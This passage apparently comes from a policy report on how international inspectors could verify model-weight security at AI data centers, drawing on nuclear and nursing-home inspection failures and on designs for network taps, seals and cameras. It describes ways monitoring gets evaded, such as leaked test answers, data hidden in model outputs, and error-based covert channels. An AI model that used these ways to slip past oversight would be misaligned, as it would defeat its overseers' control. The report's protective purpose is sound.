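The inquiry also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Y-12 and the other Oak Ridge sites. Several said such leaks went back to the mid-1980s. By their account, managers had told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would approach, what their target was, and whether they would use a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had this information about three weeks ahead and made special plans. Managers also reportedly replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby.

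This part of the evidence is weaker. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the witnesses credible, but no document confirmed or refuted their accounts. Two guard company employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained its guards at the site's most vulnerable points, where tests were also concentrated, so a guard might have mistaken ordinary training for a leak. However, a company official had admitted that the company used standby guards in earlier tests.

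Knowing the date of a test was enough to arrange for more and better guards, but planning for a particular attack required knowing the test's content, which an inspector can keep secret even when everyone knows the date. By 2001, the guard company had introduced a partial remedy for the standby guards. Officials would note where every guard was at a chosen moment and start the exercise from those positions. This excludes people who wouldn't normally be there, provided nobody knows the moment in advance.

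The content of the tests leaked partly because the company being tested also helped plan them. For the 2012 inspection that followed the break-in at Y-12, the government emailed a written test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. From there it reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid even though it was labeled a test key. Investigators doubted the guards' claim that they hadn't meant to cheat but couldn't disprove it. An international body that needs a host's help to set up a test faces the same risk, even if the host is honest.

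### Visits that overlapped and found nothing

On August 30, 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The flight crew thought the missiles had no warheads. Four groups at Minot, starting with the crew that opened the storage building, should have checked the missiles before takeoff, and none did so properly. A crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads after unloading.

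The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, described procedures that had weakened over years in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The first check in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before anything else began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer during the check. Staff had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a sheet of paper. Crews had also stopped signing for the missiles by serial number at each handover.

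According to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), the Air Force inspected each nuclear unit every 18 months, with 65 to 80 inspectors on site for six to eight days. They regularly examined the steps that went wrong at Minot, from taking weapons out of storage to the aircrew's acceptance of them. The timing formula would give a 100 percent chance that such visits overlap with a practice that lasts for years, but no inspection led anyone to question how crews transferred custody.

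The results were hardly more reassuring after the incident, when inspectors should have been at their most alert. From September 2007 to April 2008, the Air Force rated 20 of 21 inspected units satisfactory. A second team, from the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, took part in the same inspections and judged five units unsatisfactory, but only the Air Force team's rating counted. If the second team was right about all five, the official inspectors missed at least four. Inspectors at a data center who recognized only one breach in five would have about a 5 percent chance of finding the 90-day link in a single visit and a 19 percent chance over four visits.

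The Defense Science Board faulted the rules, training and scope of Air Force inspections rather than advance notice. It found that the rules had become vague enough for inspectors and units to argue about what they meant. The Air Force had no formal training for inspectors and no formal qualification for joining a team. Readiness inspections sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the board's investigation, told a Senate committee that the scope of inspections was "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

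Navy inspections of missile submarine crews lasted three or four days and used only 12 to 15 inspectors, although a crew is much smaller than an air base. Every finding had to cite a specific Navy instruction or manual. The Defense Science Board saw no need for significant changes to this system, and sailors of all ranks considered it effective. An international body would probably gain more from precise requirements and trained inspectors than from a larger team.

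Inspectors could also visit too often. The Defense Science Board at first wanted the Air Force to hold readiness inspections every 18 months instead of every 36. Three and a half years after the Minot incident, it recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. Every inspection takes up the time of the people responsible for security, and at some point another visit takes away more protection than it adds.

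#### The buildings next door in Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research center twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War. They went to the facilities Iraq had declared, mainly two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos, who led the agency's postwar inspection team in Iraq, said that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in another area of Tuwaitha, which the earlier inspectors had never entered. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as saying that the size of the center came as a surprise.

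Inspectors in Iraq could have visited the declared buildings every day without warning and still not have seen the others, because the agreement directed their attention to declared material in declared places. Baker notes in a study of nuclear verification that systems designed this way repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. A safeguards veteran interviewed for a video series by PNNL, an American government laboratory, drew the lesson that inspectors need assurance about undeclared activities even at places they already know. For weight security, this means inspectors should be able to inspect any room they choose on the site, including rooms the host says have nothing to do with the weights.

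Iraq also began work that depended on the time between visits. An IAEA document describes a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under inspection and turn it into metal by April 1991. Bombing stopped the work in January. The agency called the plan a readily detectable violation, presumably because inspectors would have found the fuel missing on their next visit. With visits every six months, they might have discovered the loss as much as six months after it happened. If someone copied a model's weights between visits, inspectors would find nothing missing, because the originals would still be there.

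### What records add about the past

A log can reveal a breach that ended before inspectors arrived. If the host keeps a trustworthy log for *L* days, evidence of the breach lasts for *V* + *L* days, and the chance that a visit overlaps with the evidence becomes (*T* + *V* + *L*)/365, up to 100 percent. For a 2-day breach and one 5-day visit, a log that goes back 90 days raises the chance from 2 to 27 percent. A log that goes back a full year covers the time between annual visits. Giving the host notice of the visit doesn't change these chances, as long as the host can't alter the log.

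Year-round records can reveal what an inspection misses, as they did in nursing homes. The government used to rely on staffing figures that the homes reported themselves for a short period around the annual inspection. It now collects daily payroll data for the whole year. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that the payroll data showed lower staffing than the homes had reported. David Grabowski, one of the researchers, attributed this partly to the change of source and partly to abnormally high staffing around inspections. Inspectors who counted the nurses accurately during their visit would still have had the wrong figure for the year.

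Payroll records are hard to distort because they are also used to pay staff. A home that recorded fewer hours than its staff worked would face complaints from them, and one that recorded more would have to pay for the extra hours or keep two sets of books. Inspectors at a data center could look for records that also serve a purpose besides inspection. The guard company's invoices show how many guards worked on an ordinary night in March. A telecommunications company's records may show how much data left the site, which, like Zou's satellite, would give inspectors a measurement that the host doesn't control.

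Records that the host makes only for the inspectors deserve less trust, and the gaps in them can be as informative as the entries. Local agencies in the United States run many of the monitors that determine whether their own area meets pollution standards. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that fitted the pattern. If a data center's door log has three short gaps in a year, inspectors should ask what else happened at those times and check records from other systems.

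A complete log still helps only if someone reads it. Y-12 bought new equipment for its guard exercises in 2000. The equipment recorded enough data to reconstruct what each participant did and detect some kinds of tampering, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that nobody had used the data to reconstruct the two tests it reviewed. Inspectors couldn't read all of a data center's records in a week, so they would have to read those from a few days chosen at random and a few days that looked suspicious.

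Much of what inspectors care about is never logged. A firewall records changes to its rules, and a door sensor may record how long the door stood open, but no system records that the guard watching the cameras was asleep, that two administrators shared a password, or that the person who approved a transfer didn't read the request. To find these lapses, inspectors depend on interviews and on what they happen to see, so logs can't make up for visits being infrequent and announced in advance.

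### The case for notice

Announced visits still have advantages. A team with four or five days on site could lose one of them waiting for someone to find the network drawings. With notice, the host can have the drawings, vetting files and drive register ready, and make sure that the people who understand the encryption keys and the alarm system aren't on vacation. It can also free enough staff with the right clearance to escort several pairs of inspectors at once. Notice gives the host time to examine the heavy equipment that specialists need to bring to measure shielding.

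Notice also makes tests safer. Armed guards who don't know that an exercise is under way may shoot at the mock attackers. Even a planned session can go wrong. During guard training at Oak Ridge, a live bullet hit a refrigerator, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *At Nuclear Site, Improper Procedures Involving Guards with Handguns*. Exercises are also expensive. Y-12 officials put the cost at $50,000 to $85,000 each in 2003, so a site will want to prepare properly. At a data center, an unexpected test of a power or network control might interrupt a training run. A host that knows the day can first save a copy of the unfinished weights and move other work elsewhere.

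Predictable dates are also cheaper for the inspecting body. The EPA chose its fixed calendar because random dates would have cost more to administer. It estimated in 1993 that running a particle monitor every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for every day. Across some 600 sites, this saved about $12 million a year. The argument is weaker for frontier data centers because there are so few of them.

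One argument for announcing visits is that hosts repair faults while preparing for them. If a host finds and removes an improper link the week before a visit, the inspectors will see nothing wrong, but the weights will be safer. The body cares more about securing the weights than about catching anyone. A scheduled visit may also finally prompt a busy company to go through its list of broken cameras.

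How much this is worth depends on whether the repair lasts. Chen and Dillender found both lasting and temporary responses to inspections in nursing homes. The extra staff were gone the next day. Vaccination rates also rose around inspections, and the newly vaccinated patients stayed vaccinated, but the effect on the home's overall rate faded within about two weeks as new patients arrived. At a data center, a repaired wall or a new camera will probably still be there in six months. Extra guards will go home, and an administrator who found the improper link convenient may restore it.

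Inspections can also lead to lasting improvement when they find something. Chen and Dillender examined 14 types of citation for poor care. After some of them, the cited homes improved within about three to six months and stayed better. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. So an announced visit may improve security because the host prepares for it or because the host responds to the findings, but the findings will have this effect only if the rules are clear and the penalty matters, such as a delay to a training run.

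Inspection results can still be useful for comparing sites, even when the sites have prepared. Because patients tend to go to a nearby nursing home, Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one. A stay in a highly rated home reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, about 5 percent of the average risk. The ratings were therefore probably too high but in roughly the right order. They predicted deaths better among homes that had added fewer staff for the inspection. An international body could likewise use announced visits to decide which of ten data centers most needs attention. But to approve a training run, it has to know whether a particular site meets a fixed standard, and a rating inflated by preparation is least reliable for that purpose.

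Preparation can also hide a past fault if the host quietly fixes it before the visit. If an improper link was open for 90 days, the body needs to know about it even after it has been closed, because a thief might have used it. Inspectors could ask the host for a list of everything it repaired in the weeks before the visit, and check the list against purchase orders and the log of changed settings. An honest host would lose little by providing the list if the body treated reported repairs more leniently than those inspectors discovered.

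Most of the benefits of advance notice come from the host knowing the date. The host can have its experts, escorts and drawings ready without knowing which rooms the inspectors will enter, which night's footage they will request or which alarm they will set off. For an armed exercise, a few people responsible for safety need to know more, and experience at Y-12 suggests that these people shouldn't work for the company whose guards are being tested.

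## Unannounced visits and monitoring between visits

Unannounced visits, and monitoring by equipment or staff that inspectors leave on site, can reveal much of what an announced visit misses, but each has its own gaps.

### Arriving without warning

Unannounced visits are most useful for finding faults that take days to correct, such as an understaffed night shift, a broken camera or a drive in the wrong cupboard. They are less useful for checking settings that staff can change in minutes, and they would almost never coincide with a theft that took half an hour.

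Surprise visits are also hard to arrange across borders, because inspectors who need visas, flights and a hotel near the data center may give the host several days' warning. The inspection body could avoid this by basing inspectors in the country permanently, with visas already issued. The host would also have to keep enough cleared escorts on every shift. Otherwise it could truthfully say that nobody was available to let the inspectors in.

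The IAEA has long used unannounced visits at plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. An operator licensed to make reactor fuel could rearrange its centrifuges to make material for bombs, and the evidence would be in the centrifuge halls. But centrifuge designs are secret, so operators wanted to keep inspectors out. Under a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access, inspectors may ask to enter the halls a limited number of times a year, on unannounced dates, and the operator must admit them within about two hours. In that time the operator can cover sensitive equipment but can't re-pipe a hall.

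At a data center, staff could restore every firewall rule and reconnect every alarm in two hours. Inspectors could partly solve this by first asking for the log of changes made since they arrived at the gate. If an administrator had closed a network connection 40 minutes earlier, he would have to explain why it had been open.

### What international inspectorates rely on

An international body is likely to have few inspectors and many sites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. Between these activities, it monitors the facilities with seals and cameras that are always on.

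A database at Uppsala University in Sweden records 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In these treaties, inspectors who work for an international institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other's sites. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for treaties between two states.

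This shows what institutions have chosen to do but not how well it worked. The sample of 99 mechanisms is also small, and a few large organizations may account for much of the difference. Still, an international body for AI would face the pressures that led others to remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend remote monitoring as the main method for an AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backup.

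The proposed monitoring network would be of little use against weight theft. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, all of which can reveal a large undeclared training run. But copying weights uses hardly any electricity and no new chips, so monitoring for weight security has to take place inside the facility, or at its doors and outgoing cables.

### Seals and cameras

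Inspectors could seal servers they had tested on arrival, as well as unused fiber connections and cabinets of spare drives. This would let them rely on an earlier inspection. If the seal on a tested server is intact a year later, they don't need to test the server again.

A simple seal doesn't show who opened something or when, and copying weights over the network doesn't break any seals. If every server had a seal, a site that replaced 200 failed drives a year would break up to 200 seals through ordinary maintenance, and inspectors who returned after a year would have to work out whether every opening was legitimate. Seals therefore work best on things that staff rarely need to open.

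A skilled state may also be able to open a seal and restore it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, treats seals as a useful extra layer but wouldn't rely on them alone. He doubts that anyone will soon find a way to detect tampering by a highly capable adversary without physically guarding the hardware. He would have cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

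Cameras can show who opened a sealed cabinet and when. The host already has cameras, but it controls the recordings. Inspectors who own the cameras can keep recordings that the host can't edit, and they can treat a covered lens or a power cut as a finding in itself. Scher and Thiergart would use cameras mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave the building, but the same cameras would also show a technician pulling a drive from a rack.

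A hundred cameras would record 876,000 hours of footage a year, far more than inspectors could watch. Inspectors could instead put cameras where activity should be rare, such as at the door of the room that holds the encryption keys, and review only the footage that shows movement. But if the footage stays on site until the next visit, they might not see a theft until months after it happened. Cameras also can't show what a person at a keyboard is copying.

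### The gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors can also watch a facility's exits instead of searching its rooms. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

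The inspectors at Votkinsk could concentrate on vehicles big enough to carry a missile, because a missile can't leave a site without one. They didn't need to know everything that happened inside the factory. But the factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20, so the inspectors also needed ways to examine what was inside some of the containers.

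Gate monitoring would work well for racks of chips and fairly well for whole servers, which inspectors could check against the drive register. It would work badly for weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let inspectors search people as they leave, and even if another agreement did, guards with scanners would miss some memory cards. The host would do better to stop staff from copying weights onto a card.

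Thirty inspectors could cover only about seven posts day and night, because each post takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. That would be enough for the gates and loading docks of most data centers, but would leave few people to patrol inside.

### Taps on the outgoing cables

Most stolen data would leave by cable, so the equivalent of the Votkinsk gate is a network tap, a device that monitors all the traffic crossing the network boundary. But that traffic contains customers' data and trade secrets, which the host can't let foreign inspectors read.

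Cankaya's design would have taps record evidence without revealing it. In outline:

1. A tap inside the data center copies the traffic on the links that connect a group of AI servers to the rest of the network.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, together with a list of what each batch contained.
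4. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and challenge the host to produce the matching traffic.
5. Machines in a sealed-off room on the site check that the traffic matches its fingerprint, then rerun the computation that supposedly produced it.
6. The inspectors learn only whether everything matched.

The host can't replace a batch of traffic afterwards, because the replacement would have a different fingerprint. Cankaya wants to use the design to catch a state that trains a forbidden model or uses a permitted one for forbidden purposes. But its central requirement, that declared work explain almost everything the servers send out, would also expose the theft of weights. If a thief sent the weights openly, no declared task would account for them. If he hid pieces of them in the model's answers, those answers wouldn't match the ones produced when the machines reran the task.

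Random checks are better at finding large thefts than small ones. Suppose each fingerprint covers a 1-megabyte batch and inspectors challenge one batch in 1,000. The example model, compressed by a factor of 100, would fill 20,000 batches, so inspectors would almost certainly pick at least one of them. A stolen page describing a new training method would fit in one batch, which inspectors would have only a one in 1,000 chance of picking. Both estimates assume that the check recognizes the stolen data.

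However, inspectors would usually find a theft only after it had happened. Cankaya relies on deterrence, since a state that wants to remain a respected party to an agreement has a lot to lose if it is caught. This reasoning applies to a host that might break the rules, but much less to a foreign intelligence service, which would already have the weights and might not mind if somebody discovered the theft a month later. To stop such a thief, the facility would still need a bandwidth cap or an alarm that somebody acts on at once.

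Taps also monitor only the cables they are attached to, so inspectors would still have to search for unlisted links. A mismatch could come from a theft, a software bug or a stray particle flipping a bit. With a million checks a day and one innocent error in a million, inspectors would have about one unexplained mismatch a day. Cankaya warns that if they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would quickly collapse, but if they ignored them, a cheat could hide a real violation among them. The two sides would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate the rest.

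#### Logs that the host can't rewrite

Inspectors could protect ordinary records in the same way, by having the facility's systems send them hourly fingerprints of the door log, the firewall's change log and the list of file transfers. The host would keep the logs, and inspectors could check on their next visit that each still matched its fingerprint. If any fingerprints were missing, inspectors would know which hours to examine. This would be far cheaper than tapping the network and would give them much better evidence about the months between visits.

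A fingerprint only proves that nobody changed a record after the system sent the fingerprint. If an attacker controlled the door system, it could write a false entry and send a valid fingerprint of it, so inspectors would still need their own camera at the door.

### How ready the AI proposals are

Most designs for continuous monitoring of AI data centers are meant to show what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules about AI. The first relies on features built into chips, such as attestation. The next two use devices separate from the chips, namely network taps and analog sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews, and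 the work of national intelligence agencies.

The table lists these approaches, along with the cameras and inspections that Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Approach | What it was designed to show | Use against weight theft | Readiness, as its proponents describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Reveals people handling drives and opening cabinets | Usable at once, given access |
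| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Reveals altered firmware | Some versions are commonplace, but severe security problems remain |
| Network taps | Chips did only the declared work | Reveals unexplained outgoing data, if the tap is on a boundary link | Could be fitted to existing chips after more research |
| Analog sensors | No large computation is missing from the records | Very little | Unsolved technical problems |
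| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Can reveal ignored alarms and shared passwords | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | Could reveal that another state has a stolen copy | Has precedents, but effectiveness is unclear |

A tap's position affects what it can detect. Baker and colleagues would intercept the data that chips exchange, which shows what the chips are calculating but may not show a file leaving the building. Cankaya's taps are better placed to detect theft because they monitor the links through which data enters and leaves a group of servers.

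Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably circumvent the methods based on chips and other devices until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, though inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. Cankaya aims for a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent and ideally less than 1 percent of the price of the computers it monitors. He describes his draft as his current best idea, published so that experts can find its faults. It doesn't yet explain how to protect the equipment during manufacture and installation.

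The methods that are ready therefore depend mostly on people and access. This is less of a problem for verifying weight security than for verifying limits on training. An inspecting body can learn a lot about theft from a door camera and a conversation with a night guard, but neither would show which model a hall of chips was training.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that one promising way to track how a model is used is to keep its weights from leaving a data center and monitor that building closely. If a copy got out, anyone who had it could run it where no inspector was watching. Much of the other verification would therefore depend on good weight security, and states that cared mainly about how models are used would have their own reason to pay for that security.

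The proposal that fits weight security most directly comes from Aarne, who works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests extending attestation from individual chips to a whole data center, and combining it with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras that they can view. A developer could then prove to a regulator that it was meeting its security requirements from moment to moment. Much of the technology exists in pieces, according to Aarne, but developers still need to work out the protocols, and no standard defines what such a data center must prove. A treaty could hardly require this kind of monitoring without such a standard.

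### Inspectors who stay

Unlike monitoring equipment, resident inspectors can see that guards have stopped checking badges properly, hear that a colleague still uses the night manager's password, and walk into the control room when an alarm sounds. But the host will learn their habits, and a disloyal employee can wait until the inspectors are at lunch. Residents may also become friends with the people they are supposed to check, so the inspection body would need to rotate them and send in other teams without warning.

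Recruiting inspectors could be harder than it was for missile inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers' pay in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspection body could ease the problem by hiring former guards, locksmiths and network administrators for most posts, since few of the checks require someone who can train a model.

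*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips from the start, until the agreement's members had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. The draft agreement would ban training runs as large as today's frontier runs and require approval and monitoring for smaller ones. Inspectors would come to check how chips are used, but once admitted, they could also check doors and drives with little extra work.

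#### The embedded evaluators of 2026

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders for long stays, though for evaluation rather than to verify weight security. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to model training, evaluation and deployment.

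The work at Anthropic had started by December. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. METR may publish without approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow,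 predefined categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators keep inside the largest banks. The comparison has limits, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the supervision. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

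OpenAI announced its first phase on November 16 with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task. The list includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

The terms are narrower than September's promise. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December. Apollo's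 team of six will stay for four months, but Apollo gave no starting date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

None of the published assignments covers theft of weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, all about whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will study what happens inside models and METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These evaluators might overhear that a storage system is badly protected, but none of their tasks would take them to a data center to inspect it.

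Some of Transluce's and Apollo's terms with OpenAI would still be useful in an inspection agreement. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Weight-security inspectors could adopt Transluce's rule unchanged, but Apollo's would be a serious problem for them, because an employee's account is often the only evidence that people ignore an alarm.

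### Whether the monitors could leak the weights

A host can object that monitoring equipment is worse than a visit, because an inspector leaves after a few days while a foreign device could sit next to the country's most valuable computers for years, with a cable to the outside. Cankaya therefore assumes that the inspecting state is trying to steal the weights. He identifies three routes: the link that carries the device's reports, signals that escape the building, and corrupt inspectors or guards.

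Keeping the data on site removes much of the danger from the first route. Taps would send fingerprints, and sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals would send only an alarm. The host could also cap the speed of the reporting link. If each 1-megabyte batch produced a 32-byte fingerprint, a boundary link of 1 megabit a second would need a reporting link of only 32 bits a second. At that speed, a thief would need about 158 years to send even the hundredfold-compressed model. A boundary link of 10 gigabits a second would need a reporting link of 320 kilobits a second, which could carry the same copy out in less than six days, so each fingerprint there would have to cover a much larger batch.

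The host can also check the reports as they leave. Cankaya would split the outgoing light so that the host receives exactly what the inspectors receive. Since the host has the original traffic, it can compute the fingerprints itself and notice if the tap sent anything else. The host's equipment would then convert the signal to electricity and back to light, which strips out data hidden in the light itself, and would vary the timing. Another splitter would return the result to the inspectors' device to confirm that the host hadn't altered the message.

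The inspectors' challenges would arrive over a data diode, so nothing could travel back along that link. An air-gapped facility would still need a new outgoing link to send the fingerprints, unless the inspectors collected them in person. The objection to adding a link is stronger at an air-gapped facility than at a site that already serves customers over the internet.

Both sides would inspect the parts that control where data flows. This is practical for simple optical parts. A basic splitter, for example, is little more than two glass fibers fused together, and an expert can examine it under a microscope. Inspecting chips isn't practical, because malicious changes can be hidden in them without adding any circuits, as researchers have shown. Cankaya says that three decades of work on electronics that rival nuclear states could both trust has produced only extremely simple devices. Since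 joint inspection can't establish that a camera or a tap is harmless, the host has to assume the device is compromised and control every cable and signal that leaves it.

Small leaks would still be possible. A malicious device could deliberately produce errors and convey one bit with each. Sending the compressed model this way would take 160 billion errors, which nobody could overlook, but sending a typical 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. Cankaya would set a limit on errors and investigate any device that exceeded it. The limit would have to be low enough to protect keys as well as weights, and a host could make a leaked key less useful by changing its keys often.

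A camera pointed at a desk could record a password, so inspectors could aim cameras at doors and cabinets and let the host check the view. Baker and colleagues recommend extensive vetting of taps and sensors, and tight limits on what they can do. Passive seals carry the least risk because they have no electronics and send no data. A cautious host could accept seals first, then cameras that record on site, and taps only after engineers from both sides had tried to break them.
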